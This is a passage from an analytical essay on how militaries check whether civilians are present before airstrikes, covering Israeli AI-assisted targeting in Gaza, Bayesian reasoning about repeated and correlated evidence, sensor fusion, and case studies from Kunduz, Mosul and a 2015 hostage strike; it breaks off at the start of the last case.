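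The military also had little way of knowing how often this happened. +972's sources said it had stopped checking afterwards who had died in strikes on low-ranking men. The air force reported whether the building had blown up, and the officers moved on to the next target. The 90 per cent figure for Lavender measured only whether the men belonged to Hamas. The sources described no similar test of whether the men were at home when the bombs fell or whether the estimates of civilian numbers were close.

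### Looking, listening and phoning

Some strikes involved a closer look. A soldier told the Washington Post that the military obtained real-time photographs of people inside their homes, by a method he declined to describe, and used facial recognition to compare them with pictures of suspected Hamas members. He said the matches appeared accurate. Such a photograph is much better evidence that the target is there than a phone signal is.

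The soldier said the photographs also showed other people, some of whom might have been relatives, and that commanders accepted that the strike would kill them too. So a fresh look sometimes revealed possible civilians without stopping the attack. Some of his colleagues also worried that the military had not confirmed that the targeted men were still active members, which a picture of a face cannot show.

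Two people told the Washington Post that software counted civilians in an area by running image recognition on drone footage and combining the result with phone signals. This partly conflicts with the claim to +972 that the estimates relied on phones and prewar lists, though the two accounts could describe different units or periods. Counting people across an area from the air also differs from watching one house to see who goes in and stays. In both accounts, officers estimated the population of an area, whereas staff in earlier wars had checked individual homes.

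The New York Times reported that officers sometimes used more rigorous checks than the sector model, and that air force analysts urged more drone surveillance of buildings before strikes. It found that the military had ignored warnings about its methods from its own ranks and from senior American military officials. If so, the people responsible knew about the weaknesses during the war and could have changed the procedure. An officer also told +972 that the army knew the model could make errors in estimating the number of occupants, and adopted it because it was faster.

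A cheaper way to check was to telephone residents. The soldier who worked on the 50 buildings told the Washington Post that without AI, the military might have called people to see whether they were home, which he thought would have been more accurate but much slower. A call can reveal details that a signal count cannot, such as the arrival of a cousin's family on Monday. But an unanswered call could mean either an empty house or a dead battery, and a call might alert the target.

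A warning can get civilians out of a building, which watching the building cannot do, but it can also let the target escape. The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7, fueling high death toll* recounts a case from the Times investigation in which a senior Palestinian Islamic Jihad commander survived an Israeli attack in 2014 after warnings meant to protect civilians. In 2023 Israel struck him again without warning, killing him and 20 members of his extended family, including a baby. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, told the Washington Post that in 2014 the acceptable number of civilian deaths for a high-level target was one.

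### The military's answer

The IDF denies that it cut out individual judgment. It said that its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target, and that it does not approve strikes by category. It said it reviews targets before strikes and estimates civilian harm using various methods and intelligence, "to achieve the most accurate assessment possible" in the circumstances. It "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

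It also gave reasons why civilians die in strikes that it considers proper. Hamas places its fighters and weapons among civilians, it said, including in homes, hospitals and schools. +972's sources agreed with this to some degree, but said that many of the men whom they targeted at home were in houses where no military activity was taking place. The IDF added that a commander must judge proportionality on the information available before the strike, not on the result. (Whether that excuses a commander who could have obtained better information is a legal question for a later section.)

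A spokesperson told the Washington Post that the software tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. An intelligence official said an officer must sign off on every recommendation. According to The Forward, the military acknowledged to the New York Times that it had changed its rules of engagement after 7 October, but said its methods had always followed the law.

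These replies can be partly true without contradicting the officers' accounts of the checks. A variety of methods could include the sector model, and an officer can assess each target individually using a figure that software calculated from the neighbourhood. The IDF did not tell the Guardian how often staff watched a house before bombing it, or how long before a strike someone had to confirm that the target was there. The public evidence on those points is the testimony of people who did the work, and it comes mostly from the early part of the war.

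That testimony is strongest on how the estimates worked. +972, the Washington Post and the New York Times each reported a method that adjusted the estimated number of people in a building according to how far its neighbourhood had emptied. An Israeli general had described the phone system on the record, and Human Rights Watch found data that looked like part of it. Some of the unnamed sources may have spoken to more than one outlet, so the three reports may be less independent than they appear. The evidence is much weaker on how many strikes relied on the model alone.

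Some officers defended the shortcuts. One of +972 Magazine's sources argued that an intelligence officer's time was worth spending on a senior commander but not on a junior fighter, and that in a war the army had to live with the errors. Another trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This second argument may have some force in deciding whether a man belongs to Hamas, since grief could distort an analyst's judgment. It has less force in estimating how many people are in a house, because the alternative to relying on the system was to look at the house.

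### After the first months

+972 Magazine's sources said that by April 2024 the military had stopped generating large numbers of low-ranking targets for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure. One officer said the mass bombing of such targets had lasted only a week or two, and that the army stopped mainly to save munitions for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. By April, strikes had also destroyed or damaged most homes in Gaza and almost everyone had moved, so databases linking people to houses had become much less useful. Strikes on senior commanders continued.

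In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 and Local Call, reported that officers also consulted recordings of Palestinians' mobile phone calls before strikes. Unit 8200 had been storing the recordings on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. The system began operating in 2022 and took in millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*. Three sources in the unit said that it had helped to prepare airstrikes. According to CBS News's account of the report, one of them said that officers planning a strike on someone in a densely populated area would examine calls made by other people nearby.

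Such calls could be a better check than counting phones. A neighbour might mention that 30 relatives are sleeping downstairs, or that the man next door left at nine. But officers could use the recordings only to confirm that the target was nearby, without checking who else was in the house. The recordings also cover only people who had a working phone and happened to talk about the house, so hearing no mention of residents would be poor evidence that it was empty.

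Microsoft opened a review and found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's report, according to Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025). Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* (2025) reports that Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some of its technology in September 2025. The company reportedly objected that storing the calls broke its terms of service. The decision removed some of the technology behind the archive but set no rule for what officers must check before they bomb a house.

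## Why does asking the same source again add so little?

In Gaza, an officer who wanted to check that a man was still at home could query his phone again. The new reading is valuable if the man may have gone out since the last alert, but if he never had the phone with him, it will look just like the old one. Bayes' rule quantifies how much the new reading adds in each case.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

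The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. Even odds mean 50 per cent, and odds of 4 to 1 mean 80 per cent. When new evidence arrives, the odds change like this:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false

A ratio above 1 makes the claim more likely, and one below 1 makes it less likely. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged, no matter how recent the evidence is or how much it cost to collect.

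Suppose, using invented numbers, the odds are even that the target is at home at eleven at night. If he is home, there is a 95 per cent chance that a reading places his phone there. If he is out, the chance is 20 per cent, because he sometimes leaves the phone behind and the location is sometimes wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75. A reading that places the phone at his home therefore raises the odds that he is there from even to 4.75 to 1, or a chance of 83 per cent.

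Lowering the 20 per cent would help most. If the system found every phone that was at home, the ratio would rise only from 4.75 to 5, and the chance would still be 83 per cent. If the phone appeared at the house on only 5 per cent of the nights when the man was out, the ratio would be 19 and the chance 95 per cent. So an officer learns more by asking how often the phone is there without its owner than how reliably the system finds it.

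The starting odds matter too, especially for a system that watches many people at once. Suppose it tracks 1,000 men and only 100 of them are at home. It will place about 95 of those 100 men's phones at home, but it will also wrongly place 180 of the other 900 there. About two alerts in three will be for a man who is somewhere else, even though the likelihood ratio is still 4.75.

### The second reading

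If a second reading were independent of the first, it would multiply the odds by 4.75 again, to about 22.6 to 1, or 96 per cent.

But the second reading has its own likelihood ratio, which the officer has to work out given what the first one showed. Suppose the phone can be at the house without the man only if he has left it with a relative. If he is home, the phone will almost certainly appear there again, say with a probability of 0.98. If he is out, his relative still has the phone, and it will appear there again with a probability of 0.95. The ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.95, or 1.03. The odds rise from 4.75 to 4.9, and the chance that he is home stays at 83 per cent.

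An officer who treats the two readings as independent will therefore think she is wrong 4 times in 100, when she is wrong about 17 times.

In practice the errors will often be a mixture of phones left at home and stray readings. Suppose that on 15 per cent of his nights out the man leaves the phone at home, where the system finds it 95 per cent of the time. On the other nights, a stray reading puts the phone at the house just under 7 per cent of the time. Overall, the system still places the phone at the house on 20 per cent of his nights out, so the first reading gives an 83 per cent chance that he is home, as before. If the stray readings are independent of one another, a second reading rules out most of them and raises that chance to 87 per cent. Further readings add almost nothing, because the officer is by then nearly certain where the phone is, and the remaining doubt is whether the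 man is with it.

| Readings that place the phone at the house | Independent errors | Phone left with a relative | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 96% | 83% | 87% |
| 3 | 99% | 83% | 87% |

To get past 87 per cent, the officer needs a source that can fail in a different way. Suppose a neighbour would report the man home 70 per cent of the time if he was, and 25 per cent of the time if he was not. She is less reliable than the phone on both counts, with a ratio of only 2.8. But if her mistakes are unrelated to who is carrying the phone, her report that he is home raises the chance that he is there from 83 per cent to 93 per cent. No number of extra phone readings could do that in the mixed case.

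A second query of a target database is the extreme case. Unless someone has edited the entry in the meantime, the query returns the same answer whether the entry is right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

### What the reading implies about the family

So far the claim has been that the target is present. To judge whether civilians are absent, the officer has to compare how likely the same reading is with and without civilians in the house.

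If the man sleeps at the same address regardless of who else is there, his phone is equally likely to appear there whether or not a family is in the house. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the reading is not evidence for or against the presence of civilians. An officer who thought there was a 50 per cent chance of civilians before the reading should still think so after it, even if the same reading is repeated ten times.

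Most people, though, sleep where their families sleep. Suppose the odds are even that the man's family is at the house tonight, and that he sleeps there on 80 per cent of the nights when they are there but only 30 per cent of the nights when they have gone elsewhere. With the error rates used earlier, the chance that his phone appears at the house is:

- with the family there: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.80
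- with the family away: 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.425

The ratio is about 1.9, which raises the chance that the family is in the house from 50 to 65 per cent. A more reliable reading would raise it further, to 73 per cent if the officer could be certain that the man was there. Stronger evidence that she has found the target should therefore make her more confident that his children are with him.

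Evidence that civilians are absent must be less likely to appear when they are present. Camera footage of an empty bedroom would qualify, as would a neighbour's report of seeing the family leave with their bags. A view that shows nobody is weaker evidence if it could easily have missed someone.

### Double counting in machines and in intelligence

Engineers ran into the same problem when they began combining readings from several sensors into one estimate, which they call sensor fusion. A self-driving car, for example, may combine a satellite position, camera images and a map. The standard method gives more weight to more precise readings, and each independent reading reduces the estimate's stated error.

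*State Estimation* (2026), a technical text on such methods, describes combining an estimate with an exact copy of itself. The standard formula treats the two as independent, so it halves the variance, which is the square of the typical error, as if a second sensor had agreed with the first. But neither the estimate nor its true error has changed. The text calls the result inconsistent because its stated uncertainty is smaller than its real uncertainty.

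The text also describes two parties that keep sending each other their estimates, each treating whatever arrives as fresh evidence. Suppose each starts with its own measurement of a phone's position, with a typical error of 20 metres. After one message, the receiver combines the two measurements and claims an error of about 14 metres, which is correct if they were independent. It sends that estimate back, and the other party combines it with its own measurement, which the estimate already includes, and claims 11.5 metres. After ten messages the claimed error is 1.7 metres, although neither party has measured anything new and the smallest error either can justify is still about 14 metres.

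*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, gives three reasons why two streams of measurements may share errors. The same disturbance may affect both, they may rely on the same map or prior assumption, or one may already contain measurements from the other. All three could arise in targeting. A power cut can disconnect every phone in a street at once. Two analysts can look up the same out-of-date address. And if staff entered a man's address in a database because his phone spent its nights there, a later match between the phone and the database isn't independent confirmation, because the address came from the phone.

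In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a remedy, covariance intersection, for cases where nobody knows how far two estimates share their errors. For a single quantity, such as a position along a street, the rule is:

1 ÷ combined variance = w ÷ first variance + (1 − w) ÷ second variance

The standard method in effect gives each estimate a full weight of 1. Covariance intersection gives them weights of w and 1 − w, where w lies between 0 and 1, so combining an estimate with its own copy leaves its variance unchanged.

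Because it is this cautious, covariance intersection also discounts evidence that really is independent. For a single quantity, it can only match the more precise of the two estimates. It can gain more when each source is precise about something different. Suppose one sensor locates a phone to within 5 metres east to west but only 100 metres north to south, and another does the reverse. The method can combine them into an estimate good to about 7 metres in both directions, even if nobody knows how their errors are related.

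*Principles of Robot Autonomy* also recommends two habits that apply to human organisations. The first is to pass on what a new measurement added instead of a finished conclusion. An officer who receives "phone seen at this address at 23:04" can tell that she already has that reading, but she couldn't tell from "target confirmed at home". The second is to compare the stated errors with the actual errors, and to treat a persistent gap as a sign that somebody has overlooked a shared cause. According to +972 Magazine's sources, the Israeli military had stopped checking who died in strikes on low-ranking men, so it could no longer find such a gap.

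Intelligence analysts call the human version of this circular reporting. An informant tells the same story to two agencies, each writes it up in its own words, and a third agency treats the two reports as separate evidence. It also happens when an agency passes a claim to an ally and later receives it back as confirmation. The reports can differ in date, wording and letterhead, so the repetition is harder to see than in a phone log. Analysts can guard against this by tracing each report to the person or device that first produced it and counting those origins instead of the reports. A rule requiring two sources for a target, like the one the Israeli military reportedly had before the war, depends on accurate tracing.

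### Kunduz, September 2009

On 3 September 2009, insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers in Kunduz province, in northern Afghanistan, and killed one of the drivers. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, about seven kilometres from a German base. The insurgents brought in people from nearby villages to siphon off fuel so the tankers could move again. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) describes that night's events. An Afghan father brought the case after losing two sons in the strike that followed.

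At around 8 p.m., an informant told the base about the hijacking. At about 12.15 a.m., a surveillance aircraft found the two tankers, and its video showed them with several other vehicles and many people. A quarter of an hour later, the informant reported that armed insurgents were emptying the tankers and that no civilians were there. His description matched the video.

The aircraft ran low on fuel and left at 12.48. Two American F-15 fighters replaced it at about 1.10. Their pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the people, but the German commander refused. At 1.49 the jets dropped two 500-pound bombs on his order.

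The commander, Colonel Georg Klein, explained his decision to a German parliamentary inquiry in February 2010. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 6. Sitzung des Verteidigungsausschusses* (2010) is the published, redacted transcript. Klein said that when he arrived at the command post, he refused a proposal to bomb straight away because he did not know enough. At his request, an intelligence officer then went back to the informant seven more times. Each time the answer was that only insurgents, and expressly no civilians, were present.

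Suppose the informant would deny that civilians were present 95 per cent of the time if there were none, and 25 per cent of the time if there were some. One denial would then have a likelihood ratio of 3.8, which would raise the chance that no civilians were there from 50 to 79 per cent. Eight independent denials would multiply the odds by 3.8⁸, or more than 43,000, and make it almost certain that no civilians were there. But if the informant was wrong the first time because he was lying, could not see well, or took villagers for fighters, he would probably be wrong for the same reason the next seven times. The chance would therefore stay close to 79 per cent, unless he had noticed a change between answers.

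The informant may also have meant something different by "civilian". According to Klein, the information was that the people were insurgents and their immediate supporters, with no uninvolved civilians. The German federal prosecutor later counted as civilians both the people helping to free the tankers and those taking fuel for themselves. If the informant classed the villagers as supporters, he could have seen the scene perfectly and still answered "no civilians" every time. This is a guess, but repeating the question would not have fixed such an error, while asking who was siphoning the fuel and where they had come from might have.

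The intelligence officer reached the informant through an interpreter, outside the command post, and then reported to Klein, who never learned who the informant was. Every answer passed through the same people, who could introduce mistakes but could not serve as a second witness because they had not seen the sandbank.

The video was a separate source, and Klein said the informant's account agreed almost completely with what he could see on it, which convinced him that the man had a direct view of the sandbank. The applicant in the Strasbourg case alleged that the informant had not been there, but a German appeal court found that the applicant had offered no suitable evidence for this. Even if Klein was right, the match covered only what both sources could show, such as the stuck trucks and the vehicles that had come to tow them. It made the informant more credible as an observer but did not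 test what he said about who the people were, because the video could not show that. The prosecutor noted that Taliban fighters dressed like civilians, so the pilots could not have told them apart by sight.

According to Klein, the crew of the first aircraft reported rifles and anti-tank weapons among the people. That was good evidence that fighters were present, which nobody disputes, but much weaker evidence that everyone there was a fighter. Armed men and the villagers they had brought in to siphon fuel would look much the same from above as a group made up only of fighters.

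Other observations that night had the same weakness. Klein and his air controller saw people leave the sandbank and return, and concluded that the insurgents had noticed the aircraft and were not taking them seriously. Villagers carrying fuel home might also come and go. Klein attributed the number of people at the site to insurgent commanders calling in other groups and sympathisers, but villagers coming for fuel would also explain it. For both observations, the likelihood ratio for civilian absence is probably close to 1.

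Klein had reasons apart from the informant to expect no civilians. It was after midnight, the sandbank was a known insurgent crossing, and the nearest village was at least 850 metres away. It was also Ramadan, when, he said, people stayed at home at night. In Bayes' terms, these facts were reasonable grounds for starting odds that favoured absence. But they applied to an ordinary night on that riverbank, and two stranded tankers full of fuel had made this one unusual. The applicant, unlike Klein, argued that Ramadan was why many civilians were outside, but the appeal court found this unsupported too.

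Klein testified that he also asked whether the intelligence officer could bring in other informants or use electronic surveillance. The prosecutor concluded there had been no time for further reconnaissance. Klein feared that the tankers would come free at any moment and be used as rolling bombs against his base or the Afghan police, and that he would lose the aircraft to another emergency. The time pressure explains why he did not wait for a better source, but he still learned no more from the informant's eighth answer than from the second.

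About ten minutes after the bombs fell, the same informant reported around 70 dead, including two insurgent leaders, and no civilian victims. Klein told the inquiry that this confirmed his assessment, but it was the informant's ninth answer about civilians. His death toll was also doubtful, because it matched the German estimate of how many people had been on the sandbank, and some of them had fled. The German staff reported 56 dead and 14 fled. They assumed that the bombs had killed about 80 per cent of the 70 people there and did not count the dead. The next day, Klein also received a report from the Afghan side that all the dead were insurgents and that no women or children had been there.

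The applicant's sons, aged 12 and 8, were among the dead. Nobody has established the full toll. According to the European Court of Human Rights, an Afghan government commission counted 69 insurgents and 30 civilians killed, while the United Nations mission in Afghanistan counted 74 civilians, many of them children. The German prosecutor thought about 50 people had been killed or injured, most of them Taliban. A German parliamentary commission found reports ranging from 14 to 142 dead.

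The UN mission said it should have been clear that many civilians were near the trucks. The prosecutor found that Klein had no reason to suspect this, and Klein said he would not have ordered the attack if he had thought children might be there. He very likely believed what he was told. He said he spent almost an hour and a half checking, but most of what he learned about civilians in that time came from one man, who kept giving the same answer.

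### What a repeat check can catch

Klein's calls did have one sound purpose, which was to follow events. If a crowd of villagers had arrived at one o'clock and the informant had recognised them as villagers, Klein would have learned of it by calling again. Checking with the same source again is most useful when the source was right the first time and the situation may have changed since.

For a phone, the most important change is movement. In the last section's example, a man who was at home at 8 p.m. had about a 70 per cent chance of still being there for a strike at 3 a.m. Suppose an officer queries his phone again just before the strike. If he is still there, the phone appears at the house 98 per cent of the time. If he has left, it appears there 10 per cent of the time, because he sometimes leaves it behind. A reading at the house therefore has a likelihood ratio of 9.8 and raises the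 chance that he is there to 96 per cent. A reading somewhere else lowers that chance to about 5 per cent.

The same query had a ratio of only 1.03 in the earlier case, where the man might have left his phone with a relative and the doubt was whether he had been with it in the first place. The query is more informative here because the doubt is whether he has left since the last reading, and a man who leaves usually takes his phone.

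A repeat check can save civilians in this way even though it provides no information about them. Among 100 planned strikes of this kind, about 30 targets would have left by 3 a.m. The new query would detect about 27 of those departures, and an officer who then called off the strike would spare anyone else in the building. +972 Magazine described a case in which the target had moved with his family between the evening alert and a 3 a.m. strike. A repeat query might have saved the two other families in the building, though it could not have revealed that they were there.

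In about 72 of the 100 cases, the phone would still appear at the house and the strike could go ahead. The officer would have much better evidence that the target was in those houses, but she would know no more than before about who else was inside.

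## What can a fresh look from above show, and what does it miss?

To find out who else is in the house, an officer needs a view of the house itself. The view usually comes from an aircraft, because a person sent to the door would be in danger and might alert the target. An overhead camera can show her a child, which no phone query can do. How strongly an empty yard suggests that the family is away depends on how likely the camera was to show them if they were home.

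### What each sensor detects

Most visual checks use full-motion video, a continuous picture from a drone or another aircraft. In daylight, a long lens several kilometres up can show people walking, carrying things and getting into cars. Sometimes it can also show that one person is much shorter than the others. At night an ordinary camera records very little, so the crew switches to a thermal camera.

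A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off. A person in a field stands out against cooler ground, even in complete darkness. The contrast weakens on a hot evening, when the ground can be about as warm as skin. Thermal images also lack colour and most facial detail, which makes it harder to tell a woman from a man or a child from a crouching adult. The camera can't detect people under a roof, because it records only the heat of the roof itself. Even ordinary window glass blocks most of the heat radiation from people behind it.

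Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes. It works at night and through cloud and smoke, and an aircraft can combine echoes from many points along its path into a detailed picture of buildings and vehicles. Some radars pick up moving cars, and a few specialised ones pick up people walking in the open. None of these can detect a family asleep in a bedroom. Some devices can detect breathing through a wall, but someone has to bring them within tens of metres of the building.

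In the sharpest commercial satellite images, each pixel covers about 30 centimetres of ground, so a person seen from above fills one or two pixels. A satellite in low orbit passes over a town within minutes and takes a few still pictures. The pictures can show that a building has a playground or a new wall, but not who went in that afternoon.

### Walls, awnings and the edge of the frame

A drone is rarely straight above its target. If the camera's line of sight meets the ground at 30 degrees, a wall three metres high hides a strip about five metres wide on its far side. A child 1.1 metres tall would be completely hidden within 3.3 metres of the wall on that side. As the drone circles, the hidden strip moves around the yard, so a longer watch covers more of the ground, but one drone never covers all of it at once.

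Zooming in creates another blind spot. If each pixel in a 1,280-by-720 video frame covers five centimetres, the frame covers 64 metres by 36, and a child's shoulders are about six pixels wide. Zooming out to 20 centimetres per pixel widens the frame to 256 metres by 144, but the child's shoulders are then only one or two pixels wide. A person walking at normal speed covers about 35 metres in the 25 seconds a missile might take to arrive, so someone just outside the closer view at launch could be at the target when the missile hits.

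This happened often in the American air war against Islamic State (ISIS). For *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, a New York Times investigation, Khan (2021) obtained 1,311 of the military's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. The military had accepted 216 of the reports as credible. In more than half of those cases, someone entered the target area between the weapon's release and its impact, but these cases accounted for only 10 per cent of the civilian casualties the military acknowledged.

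Some of these deaths would have been very hard to prevent. In one strike in Mosul, the crew aborted twice because civilians walked into view, and shrapnel then killed a man pushing a cart. In another, the military had two aircraft over a funeral and used both to zoom in on an important target. Two civilians were injured, and the military noted in its review that another aircraft could have provided a wider view.

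Overhead video also missed people doing ordinary things in the shade. During Ramadan in 2016, a strike on a man on a motorcycle near Mosul University killed five civilians. They included a man at a fruit stand under a blue tarpaulin, another under the awning of an ice cream shop and a third in a courtyard full of trees. The strike took place on a busy shopping street, where civilians were likely to be present even though the awnings hid some of them.

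### One child and an empty yard

One clear view of a child establishes that civilians are present, but an empty yard does not rule them out. A count of houses shows how much doubt such a yard can leave.

Suppose there are 1,000 houses like the one in the running example, each the family home of a man who has just come back for the night, and civilians are inside 900 of them. A short look from a drone has a 30 per cent chance of revealing civilians where there are any, so it reveals them in 270 houses. The officer crosses those off, which leaves 730 houses where nobody saw a civilian. Civilians are inside 630 of those, or 86 per cent.

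A long watch with a 90 per cent chance of revealing civilians does much better. It finds them in 810 houses and leaves 190 that look clear, but 90 of those 190, or 47 per cent, are occupied.

The general formula follows from Bayes' rule:

chance that civilians are present when none is seen = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Here p is the chance, before anyone looks, that civilians are present, and d is the detection probability, the chance that the observation reveals them if they are there. The formula assumes that the observer never reports a civilian who isn't there.

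| Chance of civilians before looking (p) | Short look, d = 0.3 | Long watch, d = 0.9 | Near-perfect watch, d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (family home at night) | 86% | 47% | 8% |
| 50% | 41% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 7% | 1% | 0.1% |

These illustrative values show how much the starting chance matters. After the same long watch, the risk is 1 per cent at a remote weapons store but almost 50 per cent at a family home. To bring the risk at the home below 5 per cent by watching alone, the officer would need a detection probability above 99.4 per cent.

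Watching for longer helps if the people inside sometimes come out. If there is a 25 per cent chance each hour that a family member steps into view, eight hours of watching gives a 90 per cent chance of seeing someone, and sixteen hours gives 99 per cent. But longer watching doesn't help detect people who never come out. Suppose one family in five stays indoors throughout because of the fighting. Then the chance of detecting a family can never exceed 80 per cent, and even after a week of watching without seeing anyone, the chance that civilians are in the family home is still at least 64 per cent.

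The detection probability depends on more than the camera. Someone has to notice the figure on the screen and recognise it as a civilian, and word has to reach the decision-maker in time. If these steps have a 60, 70 and 90 per cent chance of success, the detection probability is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 38 per cent. Better lenses improve only the chance of noticing the figure and perhaps the chance of recognising it as a civilian.

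The assumption of no false sightings is also optimistic, since a crew can mistake a short fighter for a teenager. That mistake may lead the military to forgo a strike, but if the crew misses a child, the child may die. An officer might therefore reasonably call off a strike over a doubtful sighting of a civilian and still refuse to treat an empty yard as proof that no civilians are there.

### What the Pentagon's files recorded

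The files that Khan obtained contain failures at each of these steps. Some observations were too short. Analysts often relied on brief "collateral scans" to decide that no civilians were in an area, and some of these scans lasted as little as 11 seconds. If a family came outside as often as the one in the example above, the chance of anyone stepping out during an 11-second scan would be less than one in a thousand. Otherwise, the scan would show only people who were already outdoors.

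In March 2017, the military struck several ISIS sites in Tabqa, in northern Syria, and killed at least 10 civilians. Two of the targets were supposed headquarters in densely populated areas. The military's review found one minute of video of the first and less than two minutes of the second, and judged this too little to assess whether civilians were there. The intelligence on each building came from a single report that was months old. Commanders had chosen to delay the strikes until allied forces advanced on the city, so haste alone does not explain the lack of footage. Drones were in short supply, especially during the battles for Mosul and Raqqa.

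In November 2015, a child died in a strike in Ramadi after an observer misread the video, despite having 17 minutes of it. The footage showed a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a fighting position. Analysts in Qatar later reviewed the grainy footage on a 62-inch screen and concluded that the object was a small person, with proportions consistent with a child.

Sometimes civilians were visible in the footage, but nobody mentioned them. In February 2017, a coordinator looking for a car bomb in west Mosul picked out a car stopped at an intersection. The footage showed several people on the pavement beside it, but the strike team never mentioned them in its chat messages before the attack. The car contained no bomb and was carrying a family of four fleeing the fighting. The strike killed seven civilians.

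A month earlier, in east Mosul, a drone crew had attacked a building that the military believed held four ISIS fighters. Three families were sheltering there. The first weapon malfunctioned and brought down only part of the building. The military's later review said the video "clearly shows" eight unarmed people moving in the rubble, some apparently children, but also that the drone's angle had obscured the view of them. The strike team reported no civilians and hit the building again. The military concluded that the attack killed eight people.

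Wrong assumptions about daily life did as much damage as bad video. In some files, the evidence that civilians were absent included a claim that people would leave their homes when they heard aircraft. Residents told Khan that neighbours instead crowded together in one house for safety. During Ramadan, families slept through the day, and in summer they stayed in to escape the heat. Where people behave like this, an empty street is about equally likely whether the houses are full or deserted, so it should barely change an officer's estimate of whether civilians are inside.

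At Tokhar, in northern Syria, about 200 villagers had walked every night for a month to four houses on the edge of the hamlet, as far as possible from the fighting. Survivors said drones had flown overhead for weeks, which reassured them because they assumed the coalition knew who they were. On 19 July 2016, American special operations forces bombed what they took to be three staging areas full of fighters. The military later accepted that 7 to 24 civilians might have died "intermixed" with fighters. Khan documented the names of the dead and counted more than 120. If her account is right, the drones had weeks to record villagers arriving at dusk, and the observers either missed them or took them for fighters.

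Failure to detect civilians was a factor in about a fifth of the cases in the documents. At the sites Khan visited, it was a factor in 37 per cent of credible cases and nearly three-quarters of deaths and injuries. The share of deaths and injuries is probably so large because people shelter indoors in groups, so one missed house can hold dozens.

We can't calculate a detection probability from these percentages, because the files cover strikes that drew a complaint or an internal report. They omit the occasions when an observer saw a child and the crew held fire. Captain Bill Urban, a Central Command spokesman, told Khan that ISIS fighters lived among civilians, often used them as shields and rarely gathered in large formations. He also said that crews facing credible threats often lacked time. These points help to explain a low detection probability, but they don't make an 11-second scan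 better evidence.

The military also had trouble learning how often its cameras missed civilians, because it mostly checked by reviewing more video. Investigators visited the site in only one of the 1,311 assessments and interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two. After a strike on three homes in Mosul in January 2017, the military rejected reports of civilian deaths partly because 82 seconds of video showed none. In 2020, it accepted that 16 civilians had died. People hidden by a roof before a strike could easily stay hidden under the rubble afterward, so a video review would count some failures to detect civilians as successes.

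### Al-Jadidah, March 2017

The deadliest strike the military acknowledged in that war came after three days of observation. On 17 March 2017, two ISIS snipers were firing at Iraqi troops from the upper floor of a house in the al-Jadidah district of west Mosul. A coalition aircraft dropped a 500-pound guided bomb on them. The bomb set off explosives that ISIS had placed in the house, and the building collapsed. The official inquiry found that 101 civilians died in the house and four next door, but it could not establish what had happened to another 36 who may have been there (Isler, 2017, *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident*).

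Iraqi soldiers with a direct view of the house had watched the sector continuously from the same front line for those three days. Neither they nor the coalition's surveillance saw the civilians enter or use it. ISIS had knocked holes through the walls between buildings so its fighters could move around unseen from outside.

The view was also worse than three days of watching suggests. Welna (2017) reported in NPR's *Pentagon Reveals Results Of Probe Into Deadly Mosul Airstrike* that two days of bad weather, which continued into the morning of the strike, had left the coalition without its usual full-motion video, so it relied on the Iraqi soldiers instead. They could see the back of the house but not parts of the front, and Brigadier General Matthew Isler, who led the inquiry, said that this left "blind zones". Even after three days, the soldiers could have missed people who used the front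 door.

The same walls and the same blind side hid all 101 people inside, so their chances of being seen were not independent. Once inside, a hundred people who stayed away from the windows would have been almost as hard to detect as one. If their chances had been independent, and each person had even a 5 per cent chance of being seen, the chance of missing everyone would have been about 0.6 per cent.

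The observers did have a clue, because the coalition had watched ISIS fighters force families out of their homes in the district. This suggested that those homes were empty, but the families had to go somewhere, and a well-known neighbour had invited them into his house. Each eviction therefore made it more likely that the remaining houses held civilians. The Malaka house in Gaza, where 52 people were living in a home for 16, had filled up in a similar way.

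Isler concluded that the officer who approved the strike "was unaware of and could not have predicted" the civilians' presence. This is plausible if it means that nothing singled out this house, but less convincing for the district as a whole, where the evictions gave a reason to expect crowded houses. According to Welna, an American commander later drew that lesson, and the military would assume that every house contained civilians in the last tenth of Mosul that ISIS held. This rule raised p and did not depend on clear weather or a better camera.

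Even a perfect view of the people might not have stopped the attack. The officer who approved it expected the bomb's effects to stay on the upper floor, while the civilians were on the lower floors. Engineers and weapons analysts later calculated that the bomb alone should have damaged no more than about a fifth of the building. The officer did not know about the explosives, which were at least four times as powerful as the bomb. The snipers were hitting Iraqi soldiers, and the bomb was the sixth of 81 weapons the coalition used to support those soldiers that day. But an officer who knew that over a hundred people were downstairs could at least have weighed the risk to them, or looked for another way to deal with the two snipers.

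### The hostages, January 2015

In January 2015, an American strike on an al-Qaeda compound in the Afghanistan-Pakistan border region killed two hostages: Warren Weinstein, an American held since 2011, and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian held since 2012. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* said that officials had "no reason to believe either hostage was present".

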